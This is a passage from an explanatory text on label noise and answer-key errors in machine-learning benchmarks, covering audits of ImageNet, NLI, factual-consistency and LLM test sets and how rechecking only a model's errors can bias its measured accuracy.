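In this explanation, signal features determine the right label and nuisance features are irrelevant to it. The signal features of a mislabelled example point to the right label, so the model can fit the wrong one only by giving weight to nuisance features. Suppose a simple linear model predicts "hospital" when its score is above 0, and the signal features of an image contribute +3. To memorise wrong labels, the model has also given a weight of 0.1 to each of 50 nuisance features. In familiar images these features vary randomly around 0 and mostly cancel, so the score stays close to 3. If a shift lowers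 all 50 by 1, the score falls by 50 × 0.1 = 5, to −2, and the model gets the image wrong. A model with only 10 such weights would score +2 and still get it right.

More data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of noise a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. The model then gives weight to more nuisance features. In simulations with 300 features, only one of which mattered, more data always improved in-distribution accuracy, but with noisy labels it reduced out-of-distribution accuracy.

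The effect depends on the direction of the shift. If the nuisance features move in directions unrelated to the model's weights, the changes mostly cancel out and the usual positive relationship returns. The satellite experiment also used a very high rate of noise. In an experiment with coloured pictures of digits, the relationship stayed positive at low rates of noise and reversed at higher ones.

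In the linear example, removing either the shift or the memorised labels would make the model classify the image correctly, so both count as causes of the error.

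## Re-annotated test sets: failures that are errors in the answer key

Wrong training labels can make a model worse, while wrong test labels distort its score without changing the model. To find out how many of a model's apparent errors come from the answer key, researchers have people or other models re-judge the test examples it got "wrong" and count how many are real mistakes.

Suppose the review company tests its model on 1,000 reviews, 50 of which have the wrong label, and the model is truly right about 90% of the time on both kinds. It then gets 95 of the correctly labelled reviews wrong. It also classifies 45 of the mislabelled reviews correctly, but these are counted as errors because they don't match the labels. Wrong labels make up 5% of the test set but cause 45 of the 140 apparent errors, or 32%. This share rises as the model improves, and would be about 84% for a model that is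 truly right 99% of the time.

Rechecking only the errors has a built-in bias, because it can raise the score but never lower it. Some of the model's "correct" answers also match wrong labels, and nobody looks at those. This matters most if the model has learned the annotators' mistakes, which is a particular risk in fine-tuning, since the training and test labels often come from the same people. Here is the same test for the original model and for one that agrees with half of the wrong labels:

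| | Original model | Model that shares half the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels it agrees with | 5 | 25 |
| Measured accuracy | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy after rechecking only its errors | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 88.0% |

The recheck makes the two models look equally good. It overstates each model's accuracy by the share of test examples where its answer matches a wrong label. To avoid this, the company would also have to recheck a random sample of the answers it had marked correct.

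### Wrong labels that nobody flagged

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used a model to flag examples where the given label looked unlikely compared with another. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, or each one in a sample if there were too many. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors, which implies that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for handwritten digits (MNIST), 2.9% for film reviews (IMDB), 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for sketches (QuickDraw).

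These are minimum figures because the workers saw only flagged examples. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed 1,000 pictures the model had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of the labels. Unflagged pictures make up 89% of the set, so the estimated share of problem labels rises from 6% to about 20%.

Many of the labels counted in the 20% are incomplete rather than wrong. In over half of the unflagged problems (9.1 of the 16 points), the picture contained the labelled object but also something else from ImageNet's list of classes.

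Northcutt and colleagues also tested 34 models on the ImageNet pictures for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. This suggests that stronger models agree with wrong labels more often. But the comparison may favour ResNet-18, because the researchers had used a related network, ResNet-50, to flag the pictures and suggest the new labels. Across the whole test set, correcting the labels changed the models' ranking little.

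### Relabelling ImageNet

Many ImageNet labels are incomplete because the dataset's creators searched the internet for pictures of a class and asked people whether each picture showed that class, but didn't ask what else it showed.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had six models propose labels for each picture and five people judge the proposals. A picture could now have several correct labels. By this standard the original labels were right 90.0% of the time, slightly less often than the two best models (both 90.5%). The researchers skipped about half of the 50,000 pictures because all the models agreed with the original label. This check is one-sided in the same way, but it misses a wrong label only if every model agrees with that label.

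The new labels also showed that models had learned the annotators' habits. Pictures of desktop computers usually show a monitor and a keyboard too, and both are ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label on about 30% of these pictures, but two of the strongest models matched it on 71%.

Two years later, for *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five reviewers examine every apparent mistake of ViT-3B, a model pretrained on a much larger image collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The model made 676 apparent mistakes on about 20,000 pictures, even when any of several labels counted as correct. The panel decided that 298 of these (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was right, the case was unclear or the original label was faulty. For example, a picture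 of an unbaked bagel was labelled "dough" and the model answered "bagel".

Of the 378 real mistakes, 40.7% were major, meaning a person who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. These major mistakes made up only about 23% of the original 676. Most of the 378 (78%) were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog.

Vasudevan and colleagues then scored a second model, Greedy Soups, against the improved labels, and it appeared to make 341 mistakes. After the panel reviewed the answers it had not seen before, 249 mistakes remained. Correcting labels by reviewing one model's errors therefore gives that model an advantage over others until someone reviews theirs too.

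The panel also reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's errors on ImageNet-V2 and found that 47 were not clear mistakes. This is similar to the 44% on the original set, so correcting both sets of labels should shrink the accuracy gap between them but not eliminate it.

Panels are slow, so *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to sort the errors of 962 models. The program first removes answers that match another correct label, which accounted for up to 60% of a model's apparent errors. It then checks each remaining error against a series of explanations, from the least to the most serious, and classifies it as a severe failure if none fits. In more accurate models, a smaller share of the errors were severe.

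The program is more reliable for such trends than for individual errors. It put 231 of ViT-3B's 378 real mistakes (61%) in the same category as the panel did. For mistakes caused by misleading clues, such as predicting "ski" because of a ski mask and mountains, it matched the panel's category in only 7 of 52 cases.

### Factual consistency: a fine-tuned model that lost points

Correcting labels can also lower a fine-tuned model's score. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) studied four datasets in which a model judges whether one text is factually consistent with another. They had four language models, including GPT-4, label 160 examples from each dataset using four different prompts. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two experts judged the example without seeing either answer.

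| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements due to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In one labelling error, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled inconsistent with it.

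Overall, a little under half of the disagreements were label errors, rising to over two thirds when the models were more than 95% confident. Replacing labels with even the models' most confident answers would therefore introduce some new mistakes.

The corrections changed the models' accuracy as follows:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 83% |
| PaLM2 | 71% | 81% |
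| Llama 3 (8B) | 52% | 55% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on NLI data and then on these datasets | 87% | 87% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on these datasets only | 76% | 73% |

GPT-4's error rate fell from 27% to 17%, so more than a third of its apparent errors were errors in the answer key. The DeBERTa model that lost accuracy had trained on other examples from the same four datasets, including their wrong labels. It probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes and was marked correct for repeating them. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong would have raised its score and hidden this problem. The other DeBERTa model trained on the same labels and didn't lose accuracy, so fine-tuned models don't always have this problem.

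The corrected scores may slightly overstate the performance of GPT-4, PaLM2 and Llama 3. These models belonged to the group that chose which examples the experts saw, so the experts never saw a wrong label that the group agreed with.

### Cleaned benchmarks and the errors that remain

When language models reach about 95% on a benchmark, researchers often attribute the remaining errors to bad labels and move on to a harder one. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested this assumption on fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. If the answer key was wrong they corrected it, and if the question itself was faulty they removed it:

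| Type of benchmark | Questions | Faulty questions | Wrong answers in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (6 sets) | 1,312 | 76 | 7 |
| Logic (3 sets) | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| Reading tables | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension (3 sets) | 750 | 193 | 16 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| Questions about pictures | 600 | 352 | Not counted |

Faulty questions were far more common than wrong answers. One mathematics problem begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to twenty. Someone who only rechecked the answers would have looked for a correct answer to a question that has none. (For GSM8K, the school mathematics set, the table in the paper implies that 9% of the questions had a problem, while the introduction gives 5%.)

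On most of the benchmarks, these problems explained more than half of the models' failures. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, every model still made mistakes. One question described someone stirring coffee with a pen, after which "it got full of ink". Most models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. On a certain kind of question that asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

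The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well answer these questions correctly. But a model that scores 95% on a test set with 5% bad labels may still be making real errors. Vendrow and colleagues could see the pattern in the questions about events only after they removed the faulty questions.

### Audits from 2026

Problems with answer keys are still common. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reviewed public benchmarks in which a model must extract data from text into a fixed format, and found a substantial number of wrong or inconsistent answers in every answer key.

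Some recent audits also check unflagged examples. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses IRT, the statistical model behind some difficulty scores, to find suspicious labels. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Even a 3% rate can leave many problems among the unflagged items. If a benchmark had 500 flagged items and 9,500 unflagged ones, about 405 of the flagged items and 285 of the unflagged ones would be mislabelled or subjective.

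The same audit tested reward models, which score the answers of other models. Most agreed with the detected wrong labels 38% of the time. The wrong labels raised the measured accuracy of one model, which agreed with them 78% of the time, possibly because the test data had leaked into its training.

Many audits now use language models as judges, and the choice of model strongly affects how many errors they find. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two AI answers. One AI judge confirmed 191 wrong labels in the test set. At least two of three judges confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. The judges differed mainly in their confidence threshold for calling a label wrong.

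AI judges can also miss errors that people find. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 vision models and reported that AI judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. The judges did worst on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because older networks misclassified them. They missed almost all of the errors there, so their corrections changed the best model's accuracy by only 0.4 points. Someone who relied on these judges would have blamed the models' failures on hard pictures and assumed the labels were fine.

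Human annotators have their own biases. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic test sets, acknowledges that its annotators knew the study was about flaws in benchmarks, which may have led them to find more. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two datasets for translating sentences into formal logic, the annotators never saw the tested models' answers, so they could not favour any one model's way of reasoning.

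### One hundred zero scores from a fine-tuned model

An audit of one fine-tuned model shows that several parts of an evaluation can go wrong at once. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to describe features of the original model. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that becomes active on a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. The fine-tuned model, called the explainer, has to describe the kind of text that activates each feature.

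A language model wrote the reference descriptions, which came from Neuronpedia, a public database. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each of the explainer's descriptions from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the reference. The test features came from the same collection as the training features, so distribution shift should have contributed little to the errors.

The explainer's average score was about 0.76. The researchers took 100 descriptions with a score of 0 and sorted them by hand:

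| Reason for the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference description was wrong or vague | 43.5% |
| The explainer was wrong | 27% |
| The feature was active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The judge was wrong | 11% |

(The text of the paper gives 27.7% for the explainer's errors, and the shares in its chart add up to 99.5%.)

One feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The reference wrongly described it as technical terms about computing, so the explainer scored 0 for correctly describing it as phrases that express a contrast.

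The headline figure of 27% somewhat understates the explainer's errors because it excludes the rare features. Li and colleagues count these as explainer errors too, since the explainer described them wrongly, but put them in a separate category because a feature active on less than 0.001% of text provides very few examples to learn from. About 45% of the zeros were therefore real failures, and difficulty was a likely cause of about two fifths of those. The other 55% or so came from the reference or the judge.

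This audit also covered only failures. Some high-scoring descriptions may match a wrong reference, especially because the explainer had trained on thousands of references from the same source. We therefore can't use the 55% to correct the average score.

Another of the paper's measurements avoids this problem because it doesn't compare the explainer's descriptions with the references. A separate model uses each description to predict where in a text the feature will be active, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The explainer scored 45.1 out of 100 and the references 43.3, so the explainer's descriptions were about as good as the answer key overall, not only in the cases someone chose to recheck.

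### When people disagree about the answer

All of these audits depend on careful rechecking to produce a right answer, but it may not do so for ambiguous examples. When it doesn't, a single label makes the answer key look more certain than it is.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new judgements for each of 4,645 examples and called the result ChaosNLI. About two thirds came from SNLI and MNLI, where the possible labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither). The researchers chose examples on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. These two had identical votes the first time:

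| First sentence | Second sentence | Original votes | New votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

The first example had a wrong label. On examples with an obvious answer, a typical annotator in this study was right about 92% of the time, so we would expect a vote of about 93 to 7 even if there were no real disagreement. The second example is ambiguous, and more votes won't produce a right answer, though it takes more than five to tell the two cases apart.

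Low agreement also makes wrong labels more likely. If 90% of people would choose one of two labels, a majority of five annotators will choose the other less than 1% of the time. If only 60% would choose it, this happens 32% of the time. In ChaosNLI, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples. (This is about 4% and 5% of the full development sets, which consist mostly of clearer examples.)

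When Nie and colleagues sorted the examples by how much annotators agreed, the accuracy of fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa fell from about 90% in the group with the most agreement to about 50% in the group with the least. Nie and colleagues question whether it is worth trying to improve accuracy on the low-agreement examples, where a model can do little more than guess the majority opinion.

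Their own results suggest that it can do better than that. They asked another 100 people to judge a sample of 200 examples from each dataset, and checked how often the majority of this second group matched each set of labels:

| | SNLI examples | MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, original labels | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| Second group of people, original labels | 77.5% | 66% |
| RoBERTa-large, new labels | 78.7% | 63.5% |
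| Second group of people, new labels | 94% | 86% |

RoBERTa-large appears to match people and have nothing left to learn when scored on the original labels, but it is far behind them on the new ones. On the MNLI examples, the second group of people differed from the new labels 14% of the time. That is about as much error as can be explained by the majority label changing from one group to another. RoBERTa-large was wrong 36.5% of the time, so over 20 points of its error came from examples where most people favor the same label and the model chooses a different one.

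Low agreement therefore does not itself cause failure, but it can be a sign of label noise, as in the headphones example, real ambiguity, as in the parachute example, or difficulty for people as well as models. One way to separate difficulty from ambiguity is to let the annotators discuss the example or look for more evidence. Nahum and colleagues report that their two experts agreed on 76% of the disputed examples at first, and on 93% after discussing them. Most of the initial disagreements therefore had an answer that both experts could accept.

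The ImageNet panel saw similar cases. In one, ViT-3B labelled a yellow car a taxi, although only its colour marked it as one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and searched for pictures of that city's taxis. They found the same model of car with the same design of licence plate, so the picture wasn't ambiguous, though it was hard to judge.

For examples that stay ambiguous, Nie and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities with the spread of human votes. A model that gives entailment and neutral 50% each for the parachute example would then get full marks. They measured the gap between the probabilities and the votes on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On the SNLI examples, the second group's votes were 0.06 away from the first group's, while the best model's probabilities were 0.22 away. Accuracy was a poor guide to the size of a model's gap.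 On the MNLI examples, BERT-base had the second-lowest accuracy of the nine models but the smallest gap.
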